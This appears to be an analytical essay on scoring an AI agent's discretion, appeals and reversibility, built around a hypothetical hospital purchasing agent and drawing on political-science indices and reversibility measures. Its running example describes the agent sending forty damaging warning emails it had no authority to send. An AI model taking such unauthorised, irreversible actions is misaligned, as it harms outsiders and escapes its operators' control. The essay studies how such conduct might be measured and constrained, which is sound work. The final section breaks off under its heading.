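Software developers have already had to deal with large numbers of complaints that take little effort to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, ended the payments in January 2026 because of the number of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. By his account, the share of reports that identified a real flaw fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. A hospital that offers only to correct its register would attract fewer worthless complaints, since it offers no payment. But its staff would still face the problem on a smaller scale, because a fluent complaint takes much longer to check than to write.

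### The correction rate

These factors combine into the correction rate, the share of wrongful acts that someone eventually puts right. In a hypothetical example, the hospital's agent commits 1,000 wrongful acts against outsiders. The people affected notice 500 of them and challenge 250, and 200 of those challenges succeed, so the correction rate is 0.2. The hospital could truthfully report that it upholds 80% of challenges, even though 800 of the 1,000 wrongful acts still stand.

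The calculation assumes that the hospital carries out every ruling. If it carried out only three quarters of them, the rate would fall to 0.15.

Changing one step at a time shows where an improvement would do most good:

| Change | Noticed | Challenged | Corrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 250 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Reviewers uphold every valid challenge | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.25 |
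| The agent notifies everyone affected | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.40 |
| AI raises filing to 75%, and overloaded reviewers uphold only half | 500 | 375 | 188 | 0.19 |

Perfect reviewers would add only 50 corrections, while notifying everyone would add 200 if people remain as likely to file and the reviewers can keep up. In the last row, 50% more people file a challenge, but fewer get a correction because the reviewers have less time for each case. Letting software grant the obvious complaints would give the reviewers more time for the rest.

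The rate also depends on what happens after someone wins. Suppose the 1,000 acts come from ten faulty rules in the agent's configuration, with 100 acts from each, and every act has the same 20% chance of correction. Each rule would then almost certainly produce at least one successful complaint. If the hospital fixed the rule after each success and found everyone else it had affected, it could correct nearly all 1,000 acts, including those that nobody had noticed. The Australian government had the same opportunity in March 2017, when the tribunal explained what was wrong with averaging, but it continued averaging until November 2019.

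## How do measures of discretion count a right of appeal?

The hospital can calculate a correction rate only after its agent has been running for a while. When it first decides how much to let the agent do, it needs a number based on the agent's permissions and rules. Political scientists have built similar measures of how much discretion a statute gives the officials who carry it out. They define discretion as the authority a law grants minus the constraints it places on using that authority, and they count a right of appeal as one of those constraints.

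### How the index works

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, wanted to explain why Congress gives agencies wide discretion in some policy areas and writes every detail itself in others. They started with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important postwar laws and added the major laws of 1991 and 1992. They coded each law from its summary in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress, rather than from the statute itself. They dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws whose summaries were too thin, which left 257 laws.

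For each law, they counted the major provisions, and then the provisions that gave the executive branch authority to decide something. The delegation ratio, r, is the second number divided by the first. The average law had 45 major provisions and an r of 0.28. They also checked each law against a fixed list of fourteen procedural constraints. The share present is the constraint ratio, f, which averaged 0.31, or between four and five constraints per law.

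Epstein and O'Halloran count a law as providing for appeals if it states a procedure "for a party adversely affected by agency actions to appeal the agency's decision". They found such a procedure in 26% of the laws, or about 67.

Simply subtracting f from r would produce nonsense for a law that delegates little. A law with r = 0.1 and five constraints would have a discretion of −0.26. They therefore multiplied f by r before subtracting it, so that constraints count only in proportion to the authority there is to constrain:

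d = r − (f × r) = r × (1 − f)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. If a law has r = 0.4 and seven of the fourteen constraints, then d = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Under the formula, adding an appeals procedure to a law lowers d by r/14, or 0.02 for a law with the average r. By comparison, Epstein and O'Halloran found that d was about 0.04 lower when the president's party didn't control both chambers of Congress, which was one of the main effects they built the index to detect.

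### Equal weights for every constraint

The formula gives a right of appeal the same weight as a reporting requirement, which seems odd. Epstein and O'Halloran also ran a factor analysis on the constraints. This statistical method looks for a hidden quantity behind measurements that tend to rise and fall together. Each constraint gets a loading, which is close to 1 if the constraint follows the hidden quantity closely and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Similar loadings for all fourteen constraints would be some reason to weight them equally.

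But a loading only shows which constraints tend to appear in the same laws, not how much each one restrains an official. Suppose Congress always required a public hearing and an annual report together. The two would have similar loadings even if agencies feared the hearing and nobody read the report.

Equal weighting is a reasonable default when nobody has measured how strong the constraints are. Anyone using the index for a practical decision should check whether a different weight would change the answer.

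### Scoring the purchasing agent

Suppose the hospital lists 20 types of action that the agent might take and lets it decide 12 of them by itself, including suspending a supplier and paying a deposit. Warning other hospitals about a supplier isn't one of the 12. The delegation ratio is 12/20 = 0.6. Suppose also that the hospital set up an appeals procedure in response to the glove supplier's complaint. The table gives a rough equivalent for each of the fourteen constraints and the share of laws in which Epstein and O'Halloran found the original constraint.

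| Constraint | Share of laws | Equivalent for the purchasing agent | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on appointments | 32% | Limits on which other agents it may start | No |
| Time limits | 50% | Its permissions expire after a year | Yes |
| Spending limits | 50% | A maximum deposit | Yes |
| Approval by Congress | 12% | The hospital's board must approve its decisions | No |
| Approval by another agency or the president | 11% | Another department must approve them | No |
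| Legislative veto | 13% | Managers can cancel its decisions afterwards | Yes |
| Reporting requirements | 55% | A weekly report to the purchasing manager | Yes |
| Consultation requirements | 29% | It must ask someone else's view before acting | No |
| Public hearings | 12% | An open meeting before a major change | No |
| Appeals procedures | 26% | An affected party can contest its actions | Yes |
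| Rulemaking requirements | 79% | Set steps, such as matching registration numbers | No |
| Exemptions | 46% | Suppliers or products it may not touch | No |
| Compensations | 16% | Extra time or payment for firms that lose out | No |
| Direct oversight | 7% | An outside auditor | No |

Five constraints are present, so f = 5/14 and d = 0.6 × 9/14 = 0.386. Without the appeals procedure, f would be 4/14 and d would be 0.6 × 10/14 = 0.429. The right of appeal therefore lowers d by 10%, the same as the weekly report does.

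Different weights would change the result. If the hospital gave an appeal three times the weight of any other constraint, f would be 7/16 with the appeal and 4/16 without it. The appeal would lower the score by a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.338.

The agent's d is about twice the average of 0.18 for laws in the original data, but the agent doesn't necessarily have twice as much discretion as an average government agency. Its score counts types of action, while a law's score counts provisions. Even two hospitals' scores are comparable only if both divide their agents' work in the same way. If this hospital split "pay a deposit" into small, medium and large deposits, the agent would decide 14 of 22 types, and d would rise to 0.409 with no change in the agent. That increase is more than half as large as the effect of abolishing the appeal. The score is most useful for comparing two versions of one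 agent against the same list of action types.

The measure also leaves out the forty emails. They add nothing to r because the agent had no authority to send them, yet it sent them anyway. This omission matters less for statutes, because courts enforce their limits. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that if Congress had fixed the limit for airborne benzene at one part per million, the courts would overturn any different limit set by an official. Nothing similar enforces an agent's instructions unless the software blocks the action. The hospital would do better to count every type of action that the agent's tools let it take unaided. Counting the warnings would raise r to 13/20 and d to 0.418.

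### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

A coder gives a law credit for an appeals procedure regardless of how long people have to use it, who hears the appeal, or whether the original decision takes effect in the meantime. Michigan's unemployment agency would get full credit for the MiDAS period, even though many people learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal. The hospital's score would stay at 0.386 even if it cut its deadline from two months to a day and had the agent judge complaints about itself.

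Repeating a type of constraint doesn't raise a law's score either. Bolton and Thrower (2015) observe in *The Constraining Power of the Purse* that a law with a hundred time limits gets a lower constraint score than a law with one time limit and one reporting requirement. They conclude that the index probably understates how much Congress constrains agencies. A law that offers only a complaint form therefore gets the same score for appeals as one that offers an internal review, then a tribunal and then a court.

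An appeal may also cover only some of the authority delegated. If the hospital lets suppliers contest suspensions but nothing else, a coder would still answer yes. It would be more accurate to work out the constraints separately for each type of action and then add up the results. Eleven of the twelve delegated types would have four constraints and one would have five, so

d = (11 × 10/14 + 1 × 9/14) / 20 = 0.425

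This is barely below the 0.429 for an agent without an appeal. The calculation needs more coding, but that should be feasible because an agent's rules are usually much shorter than a statute. The calculation would also stop a principal from improving an agent's overall score by offering an appeal for its least important action.

McCann, Shipan and Wang hand-coded the judicial review provisions in statutes to measure how far each one exposes an agency to review, and found that provisions limiting or ruling out review are a regular feature of laws that delegate policymaking. Epstein and O'Halloran's question can't distinguish these laws from laws that don't mention appeals, since the answer is no for both. A hospital that made suppliers sign away any right to contest the agent's decisions would get the same score as one that had never considered the matter. A better scale for appeals would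 run from −1 for a waiver, through 0 for silence, to 1 for a procedure that people can use.

### When the rules don't mention appeals

When a US statute doesn't mention appeals, people can usually still go to court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), though another statute may rule this out. The 74% of laws without their own appeals procedure therefore didn't necessarily leave people without a remedy. The index measures what Congress chose to add to the general law, which is reasonable for a study of Congress's choices. The question about rulemaking makes this explicit by counting only requirements that go beyond the APA.

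No such statute applies to a private agent, so unless the hospital has its own procedure, the glove supplier can rely only on contract and defamation law. A procedure added to the hospital's rules may give people their only practical route, while one added to a statute may only give them a cheaper or quicker route than they already had. Giving every procedure equal weight, as Epstein and O'Halloran did for statutes, probably undervalues an appeal against a private agent.

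If a public agency such as a benefits office uses an AI agent, the ordinary law of appeals and judicial review would apply to the agent's decisions whether or not its configuration mentions either. Anyone comparing this agent with a hospital's should first write down what the general law provides for each. Otherwise, the benefits office will look less constrained than it is, because its configuration may leave out rights of appeal that the law already provides.

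### Reading a summary instead of the rules

Bolton and Thrower also object to coding from summaries. They checked the text of two laws with extreme scores. The index scored the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 as delegating nothing, but the act capped the number of federal civilian employees and let the budget director move vacancies between agencies whenever he thought this necessary or appropriate.

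The other law provided $500 million for development loans in Latin America in 1961 and had a discretion score of 1, the maximum. Its text barred lending the money at excessive interest rates, but a coder wouldn't have counted this because it isn't one of the fourteen procedural constraints. In its report on the bill, a Senate committee also demanded reports on the loans twice a year. Reporting is one of the fourteen, but the coders never saw the demand because they worked from the summary. Bolton and Thrower note that agencies generally treat instructions in these committee reports much as they treat law.

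Two laws can't show how often the summaries mislead, especially since Bolton and Thrower picked extreme cases to make their point. But summaries of AI agents carry a similar risk. A vendor may promise "human review of any decision" on its product page when nobody has set up an inbox for complaints, or a purchasing manual may contain an appeals procedure that is missing from the product page. A coder should read the configuration and the complaints procedure, then send a test complaint.

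### Measuring pages and money

*Deliberate Discretion?* (Huber and Shipan 2002) measures discretion by the length of statutes instead of coding individual provisions, on the assumption that a longer law contains more instructions and so leaves officials less room. Huber and Shipan argue that legislators have more reason to write detailed laws when their goals differ from those of bureaucrats. To hold the subject constant in the United States, they compared state laws on one programme, Medicaid, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They needed a different control for their tests in 19 parliamentary democracies, because no single issue had come before all 19 legislatures at the same time.

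Controlling for the subject addresses a weakness of Epstein and O'Halloran's sample, which includes both tax laws and a law founding a space agency. Similarly, the hospital's agent is probably better compared with other hospitals' purchasing agents than with an agent that books appointments.

Bolton and Thrower note that page count can't show whether a long law contains many constraints, many grants of authority, or both. Their own measure divides the money Congress gives an agency in a year by the number of pages about that agency in the appropriations committee's report. For fiscal years 1980 to 2013, the typical figure was about $134 million per page in 2009 dollars. Agencies with larger budgets also got more instructions. A 1% larger budget was associated with a 0.4% longer entry in the report.

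This measure can show Congress taking discretion away as well as granting it, because every agency needs money every year. Bolton and Thrower checked it against the common theory that legislators trust their allies more, and found that agencies had roughly 16% to 24% less discretion when the party opposed to the president controlled the chamber that wrote the report.

Neither measure reports appeals separately. Suppose the purchasing agent controls £2 million a year under eight pages of instructions, or £250,000 per page. Adding a one-page appeals procedure would reduce this to about £222,000, but so would adding a page about the correct format for invoices. For the glove supplier, Epstein and O'Halloran's index is clearly better, since it at least includes whether an appeal exists. The yearly figures are still worth imitating, because a hospital may change its agent's permissions every month,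 and a score from the day of installation will soon be out of date.

### Whose influence does a lower score reflect?

Epstein and O'Halloran treat discretion as a continuum between an agency making policy and Congress making it. Zero discretion is equivalent to Congress making the policy by itself. On this reading, any discretion that a constraint takes from an agency goes back to Congress.

That is clearly true of some constraints on the list, such as a requirement for congressional approval. It is less clear for appeals, because someone the agency has harmed decides whether to appeal, and an independent judge may decide the appeal in a way Congress dislikes. *Legislating for Litigation* reports a long-standing criticism that the elected branches have less control over litigants and federal judges than over the bureaucracy. The criticism is about regulation that people enforce by suing under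 a statute, but it applies to appeals against agencies too, since in both cases Congress doesn't choose who brings a claim and can't tell the judge how to decide it.

A good reply on Congress's behalf is that an appeal can act as a fire alarm, and legislators would not keep creating alarms that worked against them. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the average share of provisions delegating authority stayed fairly constant after the Second World War while the constraints increased. They suggest that legislators who could no longer watch a growing government themselves enlisted interest groups, courts and other officials to help them do it. If so, appeals serve Congress on average, even though an individual appellant may defeat it.

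The reply is weaker for the hospital. Suppose its managers come to prefer the replacement firm, which is cheaper, and the reviewer then orders them to reinstate the glove supplier. The appeal has constrained the hospital as well as its agent. If the hospital reports that it reduced its agent's discretion from 0.429 to 0.386, a reader may assume that managers now have more control over the agent, when an outsider has gained some power over both.

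The hospital could show this by splitting the score. Together, the constraints reduce d from 0.6 to 0.386, a drop of 0.214. Four of them (the time limit, the spending limit, the managers' veto and the weekly report) give control to the hospital and account for 0.171 of the drop. The appeal accounts for the other 0.043 and gives control to affected parties and whoever decides their complaints. A second hospital might reach the same 0.386 by replacing the appeal with an extra approval by its own finance department. Its managers would have more control, but the glove supplier could not appeal.

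McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had earlier defined discretion, in Epstein and O'Halloran's summary, as the actions that no political coalition can overturn. By this definition, the hospital's agent would have little discretion over the suspension, which any manager can lift, and a great deal over the emails, which nobody can recall. Epstein and O'Halloran object that a legislature may want tighter limits than its power to overturn decisions provides. The hospital might also want tighter limits, since its managers could have lifted the suspension at any time but didn't know that they should.

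### Do current measures of agent autonomy include appeals?

No 2025 or 2026 index of AI agents' autonomy appears to count a right of appeal for affected parties as a constraint. The best-known proposals are based on the relationship between an agent and its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The purchasing agent would be at or near the observer level when it suspended the glove supplier, whether or not the supplier could appeal.

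This design makes sense for a scale meant to help developers decide how closely to involve users, but it is misleading if a regulator or insurer treats the level as a measure of the danger to everyone else. Shi and DiFranzo's review of agent documents is closer to what an outsider needs, though it rates what developers write about, not how much authority a particular agent has. A score for agents could use their stricter question about contesting an action in place of Epstein and O'Halloran's question about appeals.

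## How should reversibility change a discretion score?

Even a strict question about appeals only checks whether an affected party can challenge an action and get a ruling. The hospital's agent can take some actions that no ruling can reverse. Whether these actions should raise its discretion score depends on the definition of discretion, which political scientists disagree about.

### Two meanings of discretion

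Suppose a pollution policy can range from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives prefers 2, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they pass a law that sets the policy at 5. The agency sets it at 7 instead. The House and Senate would like to change it back, but the president prefers 7 to 5 and can veto a new law. The agency could choose any policy from 2 to 8 without being overruled by a new law, because changing it would make at least one of the three worse off.

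If the agency chose 10, all three would want a change. But the president would accept nothing below 6, which is as far from 8 as 10 is, so the new policy would end up between 6 and 8. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, work through a two-dimensional version of this problem. They conclude that a later law will not generally restore the original agreement, even if politicians notice every departure from it and their preferences stay the same. (Their model covers a single round, and they acknowledge that repeated dealings can be more complicated.)

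McCubbins and his co-authors hold that discretion is whatever no political coalition can overturn. By that definition, the agency's discretion here is the whole range from 2 to 8. Epstein and O'Halloran look instead at the limits a law sets in advance. If the statute limits the agency to the range from 4 to 6, the agency has much less discretion, and a court can strike down a 7 even if the president likes it.

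Nobody can overturn an irreversible act, such as sending the forty emails, so on the first definition the power to send them adds to an agent's discretion. On the second definition, irreversibility affects how much is at stake when the agent uses its discretion, and should be measured separately.

### The case for counting what nobody can overturn

A hospital could give two agents identical instructions for paying suppliers. The first agent's payments settle after three days, and any manager can cancel them before then. The second agent's payments settle immediately, so managers make the final decision only on the first agent's payments. A discretion score that treats the two agents alike would miss this difference, which the hospital cares about.

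Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, is also weaker when nobody can reverse an action. McCubbins and colleagues point out that complaints restrain an agency only if politicians can undo what it did or punish it. When an action is irreversible, only punishment remains, and punishment can't deter an AI purchasing agent.

Epstein and O'Halloran's index also includes two constraints, out of fourteen, that can operate after the agency has decided: the legislative veto and appeals procedures. If a right to overturn decisions lowers the discretion score, it seems odd for it to lower the score just as much when a decision can no longer be undone.

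### The case for counting only latitude

Suppose a manager writes an email, picks the recipient, and tells the agent to send it at noon. Nobody can unsend the email, but the agent had no choice to make. If the discretion score rose because the email can't be unsent, it would be measuring a property of email rather than the agent's discretion.

A definition based on overturning also makes discretion depend on matters unrelated to the agent's instructions. Under this definition, the agent's discretion would rise if a technician forgot to renew the hospital's backup service. That change would be worth knowing about, but describing it as the hospital giving the agent more authority would be confusing.

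The discretion a law grants can differ greatly from the stakes of the decisions it covers. In Epstein and O'Halloran's data, the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, which concerned military conscription, has the maximum discretion score of 1, and the Tax Reduction Act of 1975 has a score of 0. The government can't give a conscript back a year of his life the way it can refund a tax with interest. Plane crashes are also irreversible, but Epstein and O'Halloran use airline safety as an example of a subject that Congress would readily delegate, because legislators and regulators both want fewer accidents and failures are easy to see.

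Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and operating environment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead describes autonomy as arising from the model, the user and the product together. It still scores autonomy and risk separately, each from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether systems were running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

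The second definition suits a discretion score better because it lets a reader distinguish an agent with wide latitude over trivial matters from one with narrow latitude over dangerous ones. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that legislators need to constrain agencies in advance because correction afterwards is unreliable. Under either definition, that reasoning supports holding an irreversible action until someone has checked it, so the choice of definition matters less in practice than it may seem. The definitions differ on whether the danger should be included in the discretion score or reported separately.

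### Measures from economics and computer science

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversibility in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their problem was whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Someone who waits can still develop the area later, but someone who develops it can't go back. They showed that this is a reason to hold off even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks. In the simplest case, the extra value of waiting to learn more, which economists call quasi-option value, is

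E[max(b, 0)] − max(E[b], 0)

where b is the uncertain net benefit of acting and E takes the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the value of deciding after learning b, and the second is the value of deciding now.

Suppose the hospital's warning would be worth £10,000 if true and would do £200,000 of harm if false, and that 2% of such warnings are false. Sending it now is worth £5,800 on average (0.98 × £10,000 − 0.02 × £200,000). If the hospital could first check with certainty whether the warning is true, it would send only true warnings, and the average value would rise to £9,800. The option to wait is therefore worth £4,000, before subtracting the cost of delay. If a challenge would catch only 60% of the false warnings, the option is worth £2,400, the same value that the rule for holds gave for these emails.

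Option value is useful for deciding whether to wait, but it can't measure discretion. If the hospital had no way to learn more about the supplier, waiting would have no option value, but the emails would be just as irreversible.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed a more direct measure in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, which they revised in 2019. They wanted to stop agents that learn from rewards from causing needless permanent changes, such as pushing a box into a corner where nobody can pull it out. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

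penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here S is the set of possible states and |S| is their number. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. The penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

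Consider a tiny model of the purchasing agent with four states, defined by whether the glove supplier is suspended and whether the other hospitals have received an email about it. If the agent suspends the supplier, it can still reach all four states, so the penalty is 0. If it sends the emails, it can never return to the two states in which nobody has received one, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Forty emails praising the supplier's gloves would get the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in small grid worlds, where software can list every state, but no such list exists for a hospital's purchasing.

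A reviewer hearing an appeal should still use that baseline, comparing the supplier's position with what it would have been without the suspension. If the supplier's contract was about to end anyway, the suspension harmed it less.

### Ratios and thresholds for AI agents

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, were interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes that resemble Waghmare and Sufi's, without a separate class for actions that are hard to recover from. They call actions that change nothing "idempotent". Their reversibility ratio for a task is

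ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all available tools

One paper argues that an agent can be only as flexible as its actions are reversible, because even a much better model can't unsend a delivered email. The paper tests a method that finds the first past action that conflicts with the user's new instruction, returns to just before it, and redoes the rest. In 1,008 runs with one language model, the method produced results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

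This shows that the method works well, but not that the ratio predicts harm. Zhai and colleagues claim that, over n actions, an agent should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one irreversible tool out of four might use it once in a thousand actions, or in every other action. The ratio is also easy to inflate. If six of an agent's 12 tools are reversible, ρ is 0.5, and adding 12 tools that only look things up raises it to 0.75.

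*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how it could be reversed. Someone who knows the tools assigns each way of undoing an action a weight, w, based on their confidence in it. An action with an exact inverse scores w. One whose remedy leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80.

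If w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, an order that the hospital can cancel for a fee scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If the loss is 0.2, it scores 0.76 and the software blocks it. Adding one irreversible email to either sequence reduces the score to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but on the shop's tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm the refusals prevented. Kang and colleagues also caution that a high reversibility score doesn't mean an action is safe or that the user has authorised it.

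Scoring a sequence of actions by its weakest step makes sense when deciding whether to let that sequence proceed. It works less well for summarizing a whole agent, because almost any agent that can send an email would score 0. An average can be too lenient, because many harmless actions can outweigh a disastrous one.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API by agents that customers had built on its models. It then used its own model, Claude, to assess each call in context, and about 8,000 appeared irreversible.

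The estimate covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude judged each call separately because Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls from the same session. It could therefore have missed a series of reversible steps whose combined effect was irreversible. Agents that make many calls per task, such as those that repeatedly edit files, carry more weight in the sample than agents that make only a few. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and privacy restrictions kept its researchers from reading the underlying data themselves.

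The share of tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible was much higher, at 21%, but agents may use those tools rarely.

Neither figure is a good measure of harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible. If the average lasting harm is £1 for a reversible call and £1,000 for an irreversible one, the eight irreversible calls account for £8,000 of the £8,992 total harm, or 89%. Anthropic similarly notes that the riskiest agent actions are rare, but that a single one going wrong could have significant consequences.

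The share of irreversible calls also depends on how the software divides up the work. If the purchasing agent makes 60 calls and one of them sends all 40 warnings, 1.7% of its calls are irreversible. If it sends each warning with a separate call, 40 of its 99 calls (40%) are irreversible, though the harm to the glove supplier is the same.

### Four scores for the purchasing agent

The following designs are illustrations, not published indices. They start from the agent's existing score, which reflects that the hospital delegates 12 of 20 action types and has five of the fourteen constraints, including an appeal. The table lists an invented restorable share for each delegated type.

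| Restorable share | Delegated action types |
|---|---|
| 1 | Suspend a supplier, add a supplier, change a delivery date, change a reorder level, reserve stock, move stock between wards |
| 0.5 | Pay a deposit, cancel an order, return goods |
| 0 | Tell a bidder what its rivals offered, have returned goods destroyed, publish suppliers' delivery records |

The mean restorable share is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 12 = 0.625.

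**Yes-or-no appeal.** The hospital counts the appeal as 1 because it exists, as Epstein and O'Halloran would, so the score stays at 0.386. This method is simple and easy to check, but the score would be the same even if all 12 delegated types were irreversible.

**Repair-weighted appeal.** The hospital replaces the 1 with the correction rate multiplied by the mean restorable share. With the earlier correction rate of 0.2, the appeal counts 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125, and

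d = 0.6 × (1 − 4.125/14) = 0.423

This is close to the 0.429 for an agent with no appeal, which seems fair if appeals repair only an eighth of the harm from wrongful actions. But that interpretation assumes people correct every type of action equally successfully. If all the corrections concern destroyed goods and published records, appeals repair none of the harm.

A more basic objection is that the other four constraints still count as 1 each, so the weekly report, even if nobody reads it, now counts eight times as much as the appeal. The appeal loses most of its weight because the hospital measured how well it works, which discourages measurement. The correction rate also leaves out deterrence, since a hospital that expects complaints may set up its agent more carefully.

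Under stakes-weighted appeal, the hospital gives each irreversible type five times the weight of any other type when it calculates the mean restorable share. The mean falls to 7.5 / (9 + 15) = 0.3125, the appeal counts for 0.0625, and d rises to 0.426.

Even this large weight changes d by only about 0.003, because the appeal is one constraint out of fourteen. The hospital could also apply the weights to the delegation ratio. If warning other hospitals is the only irreversible type among the eight it hasn't delegated, r becomes 24/36 = 0.667 and d becomes 0.473. With a weight of ten instead of five, d would be 0.496. The result depends heavily on a weight that someone made up, and a reader can't tell whether a high score comes from wide latitude or high stakes.

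The hospital leaves d at 0.386 and reports a separate exposure figure beside it, which is the share of action types that are delegated, irreversible and not subject to a hold. Here the figure is 3 of 20, or 15%. A two-day hold on publishing delivery records would lower it to 2 of 20.

| Design | What the appeal counts | d | Reported beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal, for comparison | 0 | 0.429 | Nothing |
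| Yes-or-no appeal | 1 | 0.386 | Nothing |
| Repair-weighted appeal | 0.125 | 0.423 | Nothing |
| Stakes-weighted appeal (mean only) | 0.0625 | 0.426 | Nothing |
| Separate exposure figure | 1 | 0.386 | 3 of 20 types |

### Counting an approval twice

Suppose the hospital now requires another department to approve any action of the three irreversible types. It could treat these types as no longer delegated, which lowers r to 9/20 and the yes-or-no score to 0.289. Or it could leave r unchanged and count the approval as a sixth constraint, which gives 0.343. Doing both would count the same rule twice and lower the score to 0.257.

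With a repair-weighted appeal, the same rule could lower the score a third time. Removing the three irreversible types from the delegated list raises the mean restorable share of the remaining types from 0.625 to 0.833, which gives the appeal more weight. A stakes-weighted appeal has the same problem.

The hospital should count each approval once, by treating an action that needs approval as not delegated. The exposure figure would then fall to zero. The same change also affects d, but this isn't double counting because nobody adds the two together.

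The approval also has to be real. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A hospital that used a model to classify its own agent's actions might similarly record approvals that nobody gave.

### Harm before the ruling and backups that expire

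The suspension has a restorable share of 1 in the table because the hospital can always correct its register, but the glove supplier loses orders while it waits. If the restorable share of each of the first six types fell by five percentage points a week, each would be 0.7 after six weeks, and the mean for all 12 types would fall from 0.625 to 0.475. The hospital should therefore estimate each share for when a typical challenge ends, not for the day of the action. A yes-or-no appeal does not account for delay. The exposure figure reflects delay only if an action's restorable share falls to zero, so it would leave out most of the supplier's lost orders.

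Expiring backups make the problem worse. Suppose four of the six fully restorable types depend on backups that the hospital keeps for 30 days, and a typical challenge takes 42 days. By the time of the ruling, the hospital can no longer restore anything for those four. The mean restorable share falls to 0.292, but the repair-weighted score rises only from 0.423 to 0.426, which few readers would notice. The exposure figure rises from 3 of 20 to 7 of 20, which would also prompt the obvious fix of keeping the backups longer.

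Waghmare and Sufi have a sensible rule for actions that can be undone only because someone saved a copy. The deployer has to state what it saves, how it would restore it and how long it keeps the copy, and has to confirm before the agent acts that the copy exists. Otherwise the action keeps its original, less favourable class. In their replay of recorded agent runs, 15 of 59 additions to files met these conditions. The other 44 would also have qualified if a general statement that "we keep backups" had been enough.

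### When coders disagree

The restorable shares are judgements, and careful people may disagree on them. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat messages to outsiders as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipients forget them. The first view is reasonable when a user wants to change a meeting time, and the second when an email has led forty hospitals to think a supplier is unsafe.

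Sufi reviewed the draft ratings and matched only about half of them, partly because of unstated assumptions, such as whether outsiders might have seen a change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for a possible failure. The same could happen with the suspension at the hospital. If the register automatically notifies a supplier when the supplier's status changes, one coder might rate only the change to the register, which is restorable, and another might include the notification, which isn't.

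A stricter coder might treat the three half-restorable types as irreversible and three of the fully restorable ones as half restorable. That would lower the mean restorable share to 0.375, raise the repair-weighted score to 0.425, and double the exposure figure to 6 of 20.

The exposure figure is therefore much more sensitive to disagreement between coders. This is a disadvantage if a regulator wants to set a legal limit of, say, 20%, because the agent would pass with one coder and fail with the other. It matters less in a published report, where the hospital can give a range of "3 to 6 of 20" and name the three disputed types. In a repair-weighted score, the same disagreement is hard to notice because it changes only the third decimal place. The yes-or-no appeal is the most reliable of the four, but only because coders can answer it so easily.

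### Gaming the score

A hospital could lower its agent's score without changing the agent by listing action types that the agent will never handle, such as hiring surgeons. Adding ten such types would reduce r from 12/20 to 12/30, the yes-or-no score from 0.386 to 0.257, and the exposure figure from 15% to 10%. The repair-weighted and stakes-weighted scores would fall too.

The best protection is for an outside body to write a standard list of action types for each kind of agent. Until one exists, the hospital should publish the number and names of exposed types along with the percentage. Even if surgeons are added to the list, the agent can still publish suppliers' delivery records without a hold.

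A hospital could also report an exposure of zero by holding each irreversible action for only one minute. A hold should count only if it gives the affected party enough time to respond. If notifying that party would defeat the action's purpose, an independent checker should have enough time to respond instead.

With a repair-weighted score, the hospital could look better by calculating the correction rate from complaints alone instead of from an audit of randomly chosen actions.

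Leaving d unchanged and reporting exposure separately does best in these tests. This design is more sensitive to coding than the others, but its mistakes are easier to find because anyone can look at the named types and object to one. The correction rate should also be published separately. If the hospital doubled it from 0.2 to 0.4, suppliers would benefit greatly, but the repair-weighted score would fall only from 0.423 to 0.418.

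### What validation would require

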